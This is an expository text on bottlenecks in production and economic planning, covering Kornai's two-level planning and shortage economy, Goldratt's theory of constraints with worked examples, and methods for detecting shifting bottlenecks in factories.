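Suppose a ton of steel is worth 3 in machine building and 1 in construction. Moving one ton from construction to machine building gains 2. But if the centre moves a thousand tons, machine builders may run short of something else, and an extra ton of steel may then be worth nothing to them. The centre then has to move some of the steel back. Kornai and Liptak treated the exchange as a game in which each side responds to the average of the other's earlier moves, so that the quotas gradually settle. Lacaze later proposed procedures that use each price only within its valid range, to avoid what he considered the main difficulty with their method. Kornai dropped the method as a way of computing plans when another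 procedure seemed more efficient.

Dantzig and Philip Wolfe had published a method that works the other way round, in which the centre announces prices and the sectors reply with production plans. But *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices will lead independent divisions to the decisions that are best for the whole company or economy. In Kantorovich's metal shop, for example, the milling machines do equally well with either part at the correct multipliers, so a manager still has to tell the operators to make 26 of one and 6 of the other.

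Kornai also learned from using such models. His team worked out a five-year investment plan for Hungary's cotton industry and then studied man-made fibres and aluminium. By 1965, planners were preparing similar calculations for forty sectors. In the second edition of *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (1975), he still recommended mathematical models as an aid to planning but rejected using them to run the economy. Building a model and evaluating its results took months or even years, which was too slow for everyday decisions.

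The theoretical procedures also assumed that everyone reported accurately and wanted the same outcome. In practice, Kornai wrote, managers asked for more resources than they needed and promised less than they could produce. Central planners knew this and set very demanding targets, so both sides distorted the information they sent. Computers can now handle linear programmes with millions of variables, which weakens the old objection about size, but faster calculation does not make either side report honestly.

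### What market prices can and cannot do

Markets do part of this allocation without a central model. If a lathe hour is worth 1.5 to one workshop and 0.5 to another, the first can outbid the second. Neither owner has to report anything to a planner, and both lose money if they misjudge the hour's value. High prices also encourage people to build more lathes. When Germany lost its Russian gas, the chemical plants' customers imported ammonia without instructions from officials. Koopmans pointed out that perfect competition and perfect planning would both use resources efficiently, but that neither exists.

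Market prices are a poor guide to investments that come only in large units. Suppose the furniture workshop can add a second finishing room, which provides 12 hours a week. At the current price of 1 an hour, the room seems to be worth 12 a week, but it would raise weekly profit by only 6. Building it is a mistake if it costs 8 a week but worthwhile if it costs 4. Even at 4, an outside investor who rented the room out by the hour would earn nothing, because finishing time would no longer be scarce. The investor would need to agree a fixed fee or a long-term contract before building.

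Prices also stop reflecting scarcity when a government or a seller holds them down and rations the product. A workshop might then pay 0.5 for a lathe hour that is worth 1.5 to it. The difference appears in queues, bribes and black-market prices. The low price also gives the lathe's owner little reason to buy another. Development economists who practise growth diagnostics look for such hidden shadow prices in poor countries.

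Long delivery times cause a different problem, because equipment ordered in response to today's shortage arrives years later. Container shipping rates rose several-fold in 2021, and shipping companies ordered huge numbers of new ships. By the time many of these entered service in 2023, rates had fallen back to roughly pre-pandemic levels. A linear programme that covers several years has a separate shadow price for each resource in each year. Markets also offer prices for future delivery, but only for some goods and seldom more than a few years ahead.

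## Goldratt's theory of constraints

Managers cannot use market prices to find the machine that limits a factory's output, because parts move from one machine to the next without being sold. In the 1980s Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist, became famous for teaching managers to find that machine and run the rest of the plant around it. He used the word "constraint" more broadly than mathematicians do, to mean anything that keeps a system from getting closer to its goal. For a company, whose goal is to make money, the constraint can be a machine, a lack of customers or a bad rule.

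### From a scheduling program to a novel

In the late 1970s a neighbour who made chicken coops asked Goldratt for help with scheduling. Goldratt wrote a program that tripled the plant's output, according to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007). A company began selling the program, later named Optimized Production Technology (OPT), around 1980. OPT scheduled the bottleneck first and then worked backwards to the machines that feed it. By 1985 about 100 companies had bought it, for at least $2 million each. It ran in a tamper-proof box that produced only a schedule, so buyers could not see how it worked.

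The schedules left some workers idle for part of the day. Most American plants judged workers by how busy they were, so some ignored the schedules and made parts that no one needed yet, which disrupted the flow of work. The confectioner M&M Mars sued the seller of OPT after a failed installation, and the two sides settled. Goldratt explained the problem at industry meetings, where managers agreed with him but changed nothing. In 1984 he and Jeff Cox published *The Goal*, a novel about a plant manager, Alex Rogo, who saves his factory. They wrote it largely for workers at plants that used OPT, and it became a bestseller.

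Goldratt's later books extended the method to scheduling without the software (*The Race*, 1986, with Robert Fox), accounting (*The Haystack Syndrome*, 1990), harmful company policies (*It's Not Luck*, 1994) and projects (*Critical Chain*, 1997).

### The five focusing steps

*The Goal* sets out a cycle of five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to exploit it, which means getting the most from the capacity it already has.
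3. Subordinate everything else to that decision, so that other machines do only the work the constraint can use.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity.
5. If the constraint has moved, go back to step 1, and do not let inertia become the constraint.

Goldratt's best-known example is a plant that makes two products, P and Q. It has four machines, A to D, each available for 2,400 minutes a week. *Product Mix Problem* (Jensen, 2004) puts the plant's operating expenses at $6,000 a week, whatever it produces.

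| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $90 | $100 |
| Materials | $45 | $40 |
| Price less materials | $45 | $60 |
| Labour on all machines | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time on machine B | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Weekly demand | 100 | 50 |

Meeting all the demand would take 3,000 minutes on machine B and at most 2,000 on any other, so B is the constraint. Q has the higher margin because it sells for more and costs less in materials and labour. But if the plant makes all 50 units of Q first, B has time for only 60 of P. *P&Q Answer*, in A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, shows that the plant would then earn $5,700 a week after material costs but lose $300 overall.

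To exploit B, the manager should compare what each product earns per minute of B's time. P earns $3 and Q only $2. Making 100 units of P first leaves time for 30 of Q. The plant then earns $6,300 and makes a profit of $300, with the same machines and expenses.

Under subordination, machine A works only the 1,800 minutes this plan requires and stands idle for the other 600. If A kept working, its extra parts would pile up in front of B. One of Goldratt's rules for OPT is that "an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage", because it doesn't increase total output.

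Suppose the owner elevates the constraint by buying a second machine B. The plant can now meet all demand, and profit before the cost of the machine rises from $300 to $1,500. B's shadow price falls from $2 a minute to zero because demand is now the constraint.

Inertia can do harm at this point. While B was scarce, salespeople were right to favour P. Now that every machine has time to spare, they should favour Q, because one more sale of Q brings in $60 and one more of P only $45. If they keep pushing P out of habit, an old rule limits profit. Goldratt's warning about inertia was mainly about failing to drop rules that suited the old constraint, though Pretorius points out in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps* that some writers read it as a warning against complacency, in which managers stop looking for the next constraint.

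Pretorius also explains why exploiting a constraint comes before elevating it. Exploiting costs little and works at once, while new capacity takes time and money. If managers have picked the wrong machine, exploiting it also soon shows them that the real constraint cannot keep up, before they have paid for a second machine.

### The dispute with linear programming

The P and Q problem is a small linear programme. Ranking products by what they earn per minute of the limiting resource gives the best plan when only one resource limits output, but it may not when several do. Gerhard Plenert published examples where it fails in 1993, and *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems* (Hsu and Chung, 1998) adapted one with four products and seven machines.

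In their example, the most overloaded machine, also labelled B, is the obvious constraint. Ranking the products by earnings per minute of B gives a plan that fills B exactly but needs 500 more minutes than machine A has and 550 more than machine D has. Working down the same ranking and stopping when a machine is full would earn $11,100. Linear programming finds a plan that earns $11,873, about 7% more, and keeps A, B and D fully busy.

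Hsu and Chung repaired the rule by applying it to each overloaded machine in turn. In each round, they recalculated what each product earns per minute, allowing for the machines that were already full. The repaired rule works because it has become a form of linear programming, giving the same answers in each round as a version of the simplex method.

The simple ranking can fail even with one bottleneck if the plant can make only whole units, as Linhares (2009) showed in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision*. Suppose a machine has 100 minutes left. One product takes 60 minutes and earns $66, and another takes 50 minutes and earns $50. The first earns more per minute, but making one leaves 40 minutes, which is too short to make another unit of either product. Making two of the second uses all 100 minutes and earns $100.

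Another objection is that Goldratt treated wages and overheads as fixed, which is reasonable for next week's schedule but less so for next year's product range. Kee and Schmidt found that whether his ranking gives the best product mix depends on how much control managers have over labour and overhead.

Goldratt's defenders reply that linear programming takes the limits as given, while the five steps direct managers to change them. In the P and Q plant, for example, managers could stagger the lunch breaks of B's operators to keep the machine running, an option that a linear programme would not identify. This is a fair defence of the steps as a guide to where managers should look, but it does not justify using the ranking rule in a plant with several busy machines and good data, where software can find the best mix in seconds.

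### The dice game

So far every machine has had a fixed capacity. In *The Goal*, Rogo learns the effect of random variation by having five boys on a scout hike play a game with matches and a die. The boys sit in a line and take turns rolling the die. Each boy passes the number of matches he rolls to the next boy, or all the matches in his bowl if he has fewer. The first boy draws on an unlimited supply.

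Each boy can move 3.5 matches a turn on average, but in the first round the last boy can pass on no more than the lowest of the five rolls, which averages 1.6. A boy who rolls a six when he has only two matches moves two, and he cannot save the other four moves for later. Low rolls therefore hold back everyone further down the line, and high rolls often cannot make up for them.

In later rounds, matches left over in the bowls keep the boys supplied. With only two boys in the line, they deliver about 30 matches on average over ten rounds instead of 35, and about 332 over 100 rounds instead of 350. The loss shrinks from 14% to 5%, but the pile between the boys grows from about 5 matches to 18, and it keeps growing as long as they play. If the second boy can move one match more than he rolls, the pile averages fewer than two however long the game lasts, and he passes on almost everything he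 receives.

Goldratt concluded that managers should not give every station the same capacity. The constraint should always be busy, and the other stations need spare capacity to catch up after a bad day. The dice game supports this advice but exaggerates the losses, because few machines vary from day to day as much as a die does. It also shows that a balanced plant can get close to full output if it can afford to hold large stocks of unfinished work.

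### Drum-buffer-rope

Goldratt's scheduling method protects the constraint without such large stocks. Suppose a plant's constraint is an oven that can process ten orders a day.

1. The planner schedules the oven first, and the rest of the plant keeps to its pace. The oven is the drum.
2. The planner decides how early to start each order, say three days before its turn in the oven. If the earlier steps normally take one day, the order has two days in hand in case something goes wrong. The three days are the buffer.
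3. Workers release material only when the schedule calls for it. An order due in the oven on Friday starts on Tuesday, even if the first machine is idle on Monday. This rule is the rope, and it keeps about 30 orders between the plant's entrance and the oven.

Workers at the other stations process whatever arrives as fast as they can, and then wait. A second buffer, between the oven and the delivery date, helps prevent late deliveries to the customer.

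In buffer management, the planner checks each day whether the orders that should be waiting at the oven are there. If Friday's order is still missing on Thursday, someone finds it and hurries it along. If orders almost never arrive late, the planner can shorten the buffer, which reduces inventory and delivery times. A record of which stations cause the delays shows where improvement would help most.

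*Critical Chain* applies buffers to projects. People asked how long a task will take usually add a safety margin, then use it up even when the work goes well. Goldratt asked for estimates that people have a 50% chance of meeting, and put one shared buffer at the end of the project. Four tasks of ten days each might become four of five days plus a ten-day buffer, which shortens the plan from 40 days to 30.

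### Where the constraint should sit

Drum-buffer-rope works best when one station is clearly the slowest, but the fourth step, adding capacity at the constraint, narrows the gap between that station and the next-slowest. Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, called this an internal inconsistency, since Goldratt forbade balance yet recommended a step that leads to it. If a station after the oven becomes the slowest, unfinished orders pile up there without limit, because the rope controls only the work before the oven. Trietsch proposed tying the rope to the last station, so that a new order starts only when a finished one leaves.

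Pretorius suggests that a firm should choose its constraint and keep it in place by adding capacity everywhere else before it grows. Pretorius considers the best constraint to be the number of orders the firm decides to accept. A business school, for example, can offer fewer places than it has good applicants, and hire teachers and add rooms before it admits more students. Its internal rules then stay the same as it grows. But this works only for an organisation with more demand than it can meet.

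Spare capacity also costs money, which Goldratt tended to neglect. Trietsch proposed that a resource should be the bottleneck for a share of the time roughly equal to its share of the system's total value. If a group of machines makes up 40% of a plant's value, expanding the group by 1% costs 0.4% of the plant's value. If the group is the bottleneck 40% of the time, the expansion also raises output by about 0.4%, so shifting money towards or away from the group gains nothing. When one machine costs far more than everything else together, this rule nearly agrees with Goldratt's advice to keep it always busy. When stations cost similar amounts, a permanent bottleneck means paying for a lot of idle equipment.

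### Results in firms

Mabin and Balderstone (2003) reviewed more than 80 published applications in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*. Watson and colleagues list the average changes from that review.

| Measure | Average change | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to delivery | 70% shorter | 32 |
| Manufacturing cycle time | 65% shorter | 14 |
| Inventory | 49% lower | 32 |
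| Throughput or revenue | 63% higher | 22 |
| Due-date performance | 44% better | 13 |

The revenue figure leaves out a 600% rise at Lucent Technologies. These averages almost certainly overstate what a typical firm can expect, because companies and consultants have little reason to publish their failures. Mabin and Balderstone searched extensively and found no reports of failure, although the M&M Mars lawsuit shows that OPT, at least, sometimes failed. Each measure was reported in fewer than half of the cases, so firms may also have reported mainly the figures that improved most. The cuts in inventory and delivery time are the most believable, because the rope directly limits how much unfinished work is in the plant.

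Studies comparing Goldratt's method with just-in-time production, in which each station makes parts only when the next one needs them, have given conflicting results. Watson and colleagues cite two in which Goldratt's method produced more output with less inventory, and one in which it produced less output with more inventory. In a fourth, his method did better when inventory was scarce, but just-in-time did better once there was enough inventory to absorb variation. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in how researchers applied the method.

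Panizzolo (2016), in *Theory of Constraints (TOC) Production and Manufacturing Performance*, surveyed 61 plants in five European countries. Drum-buffer-rope and spare capacity away from the constraint were among the practices most closely linked to good performance. But every plant had adopted the theory, and managers rated their own plants against competitors, so the results cannot show how adopters compare with other firms.

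## Wandering bottlenecks in factories and how they are detected

Goldratt's scheduling method works only if planners know which station is the constraint. In many factories, the constraint shifts from one station to another between morning and afternoon, even though nobody has added or removed a machine. Lawrence and Buss (1994), in *Shifting Production Bottlenecks*, showed that random variation makes such shifts inevitable.

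Suppose a factory cuts, welds and paints metal frames, with room for a few frames between stations. When the welding robot breaks down, the painters soon run out of frames, and engineers call their station "starved". The cutters fill the space in front of the robot and then have to stop because they have nowhere to put another frame, so their station is "blocked". After the repair, the robot works through the waiting frames without a pause. If it is slightly faster than the painters, painting limits output until those frames are gone. The product mix can also move the bottleneck, since frames with many joints take longer to weld and large ones take longer to paint.

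### Queues near full capacity

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average time a part waits at a single station:

waiting time ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of time the station is busy, and τ is the average time it takes to process a part. The term cₐ measures how much the time between arrivals varies, and cₛ measures how much the processing time varies. Each is the standard deviation of that time divided by its mean.

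In an example from AllAboutLean's *Kingman formula*, parts arrive at a station every 10 minutes on average (standard deviation 8 minutes) and take an average of 8 minutes to process (standard deviation 7 minutes). Utilisation (ρ) is 80%, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 4, and the formula gives a wait of 22.5 minutes. Simulations of the same station gave 18 to 21 minutes, depending on the pattern of variation.

Now suppose that the average processing time rises but processing times vary as much as before relative to that average. At 9 minutes per part, utilisation is 90%, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9 and the wait is 57 minutes. At 9.5 minutes, utilisation is 95%, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 19 and the wait more than doubles to 127 minutes.

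Queues at busy stations also fluctuate widely. According to a Technion lecture, waits near full capacity follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A station busy 90% of the time will therefore often have a longer queue than one busy 95% of the time.

Lawrence and Buss defined a station's bottleneck probability as the share of time in which its queue is longer than any other. They calculated it for a Jackson network, a standard model with random arrivals and processing times and unlimited room for queues. If there are two stations, A and B, and the count includes the job in process, A has more jobs than B for this share of the time:

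(1 − ρ_B)ρ_A / (1 − ρ_Aρ_B)

Their measure of "shiftiness" runs from 0, when one station is always the bottleneck, to 1, when all stations are equally likely to be. It equals 1 − cv/√n, where n is the number of stations and cv is the standard deviation of the stations' bottleneck probabilities divided by their mean. The table shows the results of both formulas for three cases.

| Utilisation of A, B | A has more jobs | B has more jobs | Shiftiness |
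|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 95% | 31% | 66% | 0.64 |
| 90%, 90% | 47% | 47% | 1 |
| 70%, 95% | 10% | 85% | 0.22 |

Speeding up station B until it is busy only 90% of the time shortens its queue but makes the bottleneck impossible to identify. Adding capacity at A instead makes the bottleneck easier to identify. In their simulations, Lawrence and Buss found that several common managerial responses to shifting bottlenecks increased shiftiness, while adding capacity at the other stations reduced it. This supports Goldratt's advice to keep spare capacity at stations other than the constraint, at least where managers value a predictable bottleneck enough to pay for it.

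### Why the busiest station may not need more capacity

Lawrence and Buss (1995), in *Economic Analysis of Production Bottlenecks*, concluded that bottlenecks are unavoidable when stations differ in job arrival rate, processing rate or capacity cost. They found that minimising total cost creates bottlenecks, so trying to balance a factory usually wastes money.

A model of a single station by Buss, Lawrence and Kropp (1994), in *Volume and Capacity Interaction in Facility Design*, helps to explain the role of cost. The station receives λ jobs a day and can process μ. Each unit of daily capacity costs K a day, and keeping one job in the station for a day costs F. Since the average number of jobs there is λ/(μ − λ), the total daily cost is

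Kμ + Fλ/(μ − λ)

This is lowest when spare capacity, μ − λ, equals √(Fλ/K). Suppose 100 jobs a day pass through a group of drills and then a furnace, and holding a job for a day costs $4. If a unit of capacity costs $1 a day at the drills and $16 at the furnace, the cheapest design has 20 units of spare capacity at the drills and 5 at the furnace. The drills are then busy 83% of the time and the furnace 95%, so the furnace is the bottleneck by design.

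Lawrence and Buss proposed the term "economic bottleneck" for the resource that limits a factory in economic rather than physical terms, which can differ from the busiest resource. Suppose the factory has drilling capacity for only 110 jobs a day instead of 120. The drills are busy 91% of the time, still less than the furnace. But the owner should buy more drills, because each $1 spent on a small increase in drilling capacity saves about $4 in holding costs, while the saving from expanding the furnace only just covers the expense.

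*Optimal Workload Allocation in Open Networks of Multiserver Queues* proves that stations with more machines should carry heavier loads than stations with fewer. A job waiting at a station with ten identical machines can take whichever becomes free first, so the station can be very busy without long delays.

A long queue can also mislead. *Unified Concept of Bottleneck* (Mukherjee and Chatterjee, 2006) gives an example in which twelve customers an hour arrive at server A, who can serve six an hour and then sends them to server B, who can serve four. Both servers are always busy, and A's queue grows three times as fast as B's. But speeding up A would only lengthen B's queue, without increasing the number of customers who leave each hour.

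### The active period method

At Toyota's research laboratories, Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, proposed looking at how long each machine has gone without having to wait for another. The longer a machine works without a pause, the more likely it is that other machines are waiting for it. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the states of every machine into active and inactive. A machine is active when it could be making others wait, which includes time spent on repairs and tool changes. It is inactive when it is starved or blocked.
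2. At a given moment, find the machine in the longest unbroken active period. It is the momentary bottleneck.
3. When that period ends, find the machine that is then in the longest active period. It is the next bottleneck.
4. Check whether the two periods overlap. During an overlap the bottleneck is shifting from one machine to the other, and outside it each machine is the sole bottleneck.
5. Add up the time each machine spends as a sole or shifting bottleneck.

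The following timeline covers one hour on a line of three machines. M3 works for four minutes out of every five until it breaks down at minute 40, and the repair takes 20 minutes.

| Minutes | M1 | M2 | M3 | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Working | Starved | Short jobs | M1 |
| 20–25 | Working | Working | Short jobs | Shifting from M1 to M2 |
| 25–40 | Blocked | Working | Short jobs | M2 |
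| 40–45 | Blocked | Working | Under repair | Shifting from M2 to M3 |
| 45–60 | Blocked | Blocked | Under repair | M3 |

M1 is the sole bottleneck for 20 minutes and a shifting one for 5, or 42% of the hour. M2 also reaches 42%, with 15 minutes alone and 10 shifting. M3 reaches only 33%, although it is active for 52 of the 60 minutes, far more than M1 or M2. The shares add up to more than 100% because each shift counts toward both machines. An engineer who applies the method in real time knows only how long each active period has lasted so far, and may have to revise the answer later.

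Roser and colleagues tried the method on a simulated line of four stations. The third station was busy 88% of the time and the others 80%. The third was a sole or shifting bottleneck 62% of the time. The first was one 33% of the time and the last only 22.5%, although those two were equally busy, probably because a delay at the start of a line can starve every station after it.

*Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2003) describes a harder test, a simulated factory where three driverless vehicles carried parts between three machines. The busiest machine was active 80% of the time and the vehicles 66%. Queue lengths did not help identify the bottleneck, because each buffer had room for only one part and was almost always empty. The active period method gave each vehicle a bottleneck share of 25% to 50%, and each machine less than 10%.

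To find out which answer was right, the researchers changed the factory, which had been finishing a part every 80.5 seconds. Cutting the busiest machine's processing time by a third saved 1 second per part, while doubling the vehicles' speed saved 11 seconds.

### The bottleneck walk

The active period method needs a record of when every machine started and stopped. For factories without such a record, Christoph Roser and two co-authors published the bottleneck walk in 2014. In this method, an observer walks along the line and notes which stations are waiting and how full the buffers are.

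A blocked station means the bottleneck is further down the line, and a starved one means it is further up. A full buffer suggests a bottleneck downstream, and an empty one suggests a bottleneck upstream. If the frame factory's cutters are blocked and its painters are starved, the bottleneck must be welding, which lies between them. The observer can find only the current bottleneck on one walk, so they repeat the walk at different times and count how often each station is the bottleneck.

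The walk needs no calculations, but it works only where all products follow the same route. In a job shop, where each order visits the machines in its own sequence, there is no fixed upstream or downstream.

### How the methods compare

Average process times can hide a bottleneck that moves. In one example line, process A takes 100 seconds per part in the morning and 70 in the afternoon, B takes 70 and then 100, and C always takes 90. A limits output in the morning and B in the afternoon. But over the day A and B each average 85 seconds, so a manager who compares averages will pick C, which is never the bottleneck. In a simulation of this line, the active period method and the bottleneck walk both attributed the bottleneck about equally to A and B.

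A second simulation used four processes with random processing times and room for three parts between them. To measure each process's influence, the researchers sped it up or slowed it down by one second and recorded how much the line's time per part changed. An influence of 47% means that the one-second change altered the line's time per part by 0.47 seconds.

| Process | Average time | Measured influence | Active period method | Bottleneck walk |
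|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 s | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| 2 | 95 s | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 100 s | 47% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 90 s | 24% | 24% | 30% |

The active period method came very close, and the bottleneck walk got the order roughly right. Utilisation correctly identified process 3 but did not show that process 2 mattered almost as much. Queue lengths pointed to process 4, one of the two fastest. Roser helped invent both successful methods and also ran this comparison, which is a reason for some caution.

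He also co-authored a study in which the active period method did less well. In *Bottleneck Detection in High-variety Make-to-Order Shops with Complex Routings*, Thürer, Ma and colleagues simulated a factory with seven stations, one of them slower than the rest. The slow station changed every 50 or 100 jobs. Since no one can say for certain which station is the true bottleneck at a given moment, they tested how useful each method was by making the station it identified 5% faster and measuring how long jobs then took to pass through the factory. They ran each of 336 scenarios 100 times.

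The next table gives results for a job shop where the slow station stood out clearly and changed every 50 jobs. One time unit is about the average length of an operation.

| Method | Time to finish a job | Changes of answer per 100 time units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest utilisation over the last 30 time units | 17.02 | 123 |
| Most work waiting | 17.17 | 61 |
| Longest active period | 17.47 | 5 |
| Most regular departures | 18.45 | 35 |

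Utilisation did best here because it covered only a short recent period and could follow the bottleneck as it moved. But the station it identified as the bottleneck changed more than once per time unit, and no manager could move workers between stations that often. Thürer and colleagues therefore recommend the active period method for practical use, although jobs take about 3% longer.

More time was lost in crowded factories. When the stations were more nearly equal, jobs moved in one general direction and each queue had room for only 15, jobs took 37.5 time units with the active period method and 31.7 with utilisation. They took 42.1 time units when the method was to choose the station with the most work waiting. That method chose the first station 36.5% of the time, although all seven were equally likely to be the slow one. New jobs piled up at the first station because they entered the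 factory there, and speeding it up sent more work to the crowded stations after it.

### Prediction and investment

A manager can detect the current bottleneck, but a repair crew or an extra worker may take an hour to arrive, so some researchers try to predict the next one. Thürer and colleagues mention 2018 work by Mukund Subramaniyan and others that applied ARIMA models to machines' active periods. These models extrapolate a series from its own past values.

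Such forecasts can work when the cause builds up gradually or follows the production schedule, but sudden failures are harder to predict. In the part of the driverless-vehicle simulation that Roser and colleagues plotted, every period in which a machine, rather than a vehicle, was the bottleneck began with a breakdown. The simulated breakdowns were random, so past data could show how often they happened but not when the next would come. Real machines sometimes show warning signs, such as heat or vibration, but a record of starts and stops may not capture them.

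Even a perfect detector would not show where to invest. If a machine is the bottleneck only while it is under repair, a stock of spare parts may help more than a second machine. In a factory that makes everything to order, today's mix of jobs may never recur, and a machine bought to handle it could stand idle. Where the pattern repeats, the manager still has to compare costs. In the four-process line, saving a second at process 3 speeds up the line by 0.47 seconds, and saving one at process 2 speeds it up by 0.40. Process 2 is therefore the better investment if saving a second there costs less than about 85% as much as saving one at process 3.

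## Kornai's shortage economy

Managers in the planned economies of Eastern Europe rarely knew which material would run out next, although most of their factories had idle capacity of some kind. János Kornai, who had worked on two-level planning in Hungary, came to believe that better calculation would not end the shortages, because the economy's institutions recreated them however much it produced. He set out the theory in a lecture published as *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979), and at length in the book *Economics of Shortage* (1980).

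### Three limits on a firm

Kornai began with a single firm that wants to produce more. It can run into three limits:

- The resource constraint: it cannot use more materials, labour and machine time than it can get.
- The demand constraint: it cannot sell more than customers will buy at the current price.
- The budget constraint: it cannot spend more than the money it has and the money it earns from sales.

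Suppose a bus factory has parts and workers for 100 buses a month, orders for 80, and enough money to make 90. It makes 80, so demand is the bottleneck. Kornai considered this normal under capitalism, which he called a demand-constrained system.

Now suppose the state covers the losses of both the factory and the bus companies that buy from it. Money no longer limits the factory's output, and neither does demand, because the bus companies would take 150 buses if they could get them. The factory makes 100, and the bottleneck is whichever part or skill runs out first. An economy where most firms are in this position is a resource-constrained system.

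Kornai called a firm's expectation of rescue the soft budget constraint. The help can be a subsidy, a tax concession, a loan that nobody expects the firm to repay, or permission to charge more. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), he stressed that a single bailout does not make a budget soft unless managers expect another.

This expectation makes firms less sensitive to prices. A firm with a fixed $1 million to spend on steel buys 1,000 tons at $1,000 a ton, but only 500 tons if the price doubles. If its managers expect the state to pay the higher bill, they still order 1,000 tons. They also have reason to order more, because extra steel protects them against missing the plan and costs them little. Kornai described such firms' demand for inputs as almost insatiable.

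Company accounts show that the state often rescued loss-making firms. Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, used data on Hungarian state firms to study the effect of taxes and subsidies. In 1982, only about 23% of the firms that made a loss before taxes and subsidies still had one afterwards. Of the firms that were highly profitable before taxes and subsidies, only about 8% remained so. Managers therefore had little reason to avoid losses or pursue high profits.

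### Why shortage and slack occur together

An economy with too little of everything might be expected to use all it has. But when proportions are nearly fixed, one missing part leaves the other inputs idle. Suppose the bus factory has enough workers for 120 buses a month and receives these deliveries:

| Month | Engines | Sets of tyres | Sets of windows | Buses, if nothing is carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
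| 1 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 | 240 |

Suppose a bus factory needs three parts and cannot store them. Its suppliers deliver enough for 300 buses, but it makes only 240 because every month it has a shortage of one part and a surplus of the other two. Its workers are also idle a third of the time, even if the factory next door is short of workers. Kornai (2012), in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, recalled that Hungarian factories had both a labour shortage and "unemployment within the gates".

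If the factory starts with 20 spare sets of each part, it can make 100 buses every month. It never uses the spare engines or tyres, because only the windows run short. But the manager could not have known this in advance, so it made sense to keep spares of all three.

### Hoarding and forced substitution

When every factory keeps spare parts for this reason, the parts become harder to get. For example, a tyre plant that makes 1,000 sets a month can supply ten bus factories that each use 100. If each factory responds to late deliveries by storing an extra month's supply, together they want 1,000 more sets, although they are making no more buses. If the tyre plant raises its output by 10%, it needs ten months to supply them. Meanwhile, some factories receive more than they need and others stop work, which persuades managers to keep even larger stocks.

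The cost of storage and borrowing limits this behaviour in a firm with a hard budget, but a manager with a soft budget has much less reason to stop.

Factories that cannot get the right input often use another. A workshop without 6 mm steel sheet may use 8 mm sheet, which takes a third more steel for the same part. This forced substitution keeps production going, but it spreads the shortage to 8 mm sheet.

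Kornai compared the economy to a tank of water, filled by production. The pipe to households has a tap, because the state can restrict what people buy by holding down wages or raising shop prices. Firms pump water out through pipes with no tap, because lack of money does not stop them from buying. If planners increase production, firms take the extra output.

Firms can even absorb the goods that households stop buying. If the state raises the shop price of cement, for example, families buy less, but building enterprises take what families leave and the shops remain empty.

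This is why relieving one shortage does not end shortage in Kornai's theory. In the table workshop, extra machine time had a lasting benefit because the next bottleneck, the supply of timber, was fixed. In the shortage economy, extra output also helps at first, but demand then grows to absorb it. Kornai thought each such economy had a "normal" level of shortage, to which it returned after good and bad years. A government could raise or lower shortage temporarily, but changing the normal level required different institutions.

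### Investment hunger

Investment was the strongest of the pumps. Managers in every system like to expand, since a bigger organisation brings status and power, but a capitalist owner also worries that a new factory will fail. With a soft budget this worry almost disappears, so nearly every manager asks to build. Kornai called this investment hunger. The only limit was the central authorities' willingness to approve projects. Managers understated the costs to improve their chances, and officials were reluctant to abandon a project once construction had begun.

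Planners started too many projects at once. Suppose a country's builders can complete ten factories a year. If they work on ten at a time, each takes a year, but if planners approve 50 and spread the builders across them, each takes five years. The country still completes ten a year in the long run, but it has far more material tied up in half-built factories, and many factories are out of date when they open. Each new site also needs cement, steel and cranes immediately but supplies nothing for years, so investment intended to remove bottlenecks makes them worse in the meantime.

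### Growth that postpones its costs

Kornai had already criticised the pace of investment in *Rush versus Harmonic Growth* (1972). By "rush" he meant a policy of growing as fast as possible by putting resources into heavy industry and neglecting housing, roads, health care and other services. In harmonic growth, these sectors develop along with industry. He argued against the kind of deliberate imbalance Albert Hirschman had recommended to poor countries.

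Neglect saves money at first because the older sectors have some slack. People can share flats, and lorries can use worn roads. Suppose a city creates 1,000 factory jobs a year for newcomers but builds only 600 flats. After five years it is 2,000 flats short, and new factories cannot find workers who can live nearby. To house newcomers and clear the backlog over the next five years, the city must build 1,400 flats a year, more than twice as many as before. The early growth figures included the extra factories but not the shortage of flats. Some losses, such as a child's missed years of schooling, cannot be made up later.

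In 1972 Kornai still blamed such imbalances mainly on the government's choice of policy. By 1980 he thought the institutions themselves produced both the rush and the shortages, so a more patient government would soon face the same pressure from below.

### Measuring a shortage

Since planned prices did not reflect scarcity, Kornai looked for physical signs of it. One was the ratio of factories' input stocks to their stocks of finished goods. This ratio is higher where materials are scarce, because inputs pile up and finished goods leave at once, than where buyers are scarce and finished goods wait in the warehouse. In *The Socialist System* (1992), Kornai compared these ratios for manufacturing in 1981–85.

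| Country | Input stocks ÷ output stocks |
|---|---|
| Hungary | 6.10 |
| Bulgaria | 5.07 |
| Poland | 4.49 |
| Soviet Union | 3.16 |
| Czechoslovakia | 3.07 |
| Finland | 1.92 |
| Japan | 1.09 |
| United States | 1.02 |
| West Germany | 0.71 |

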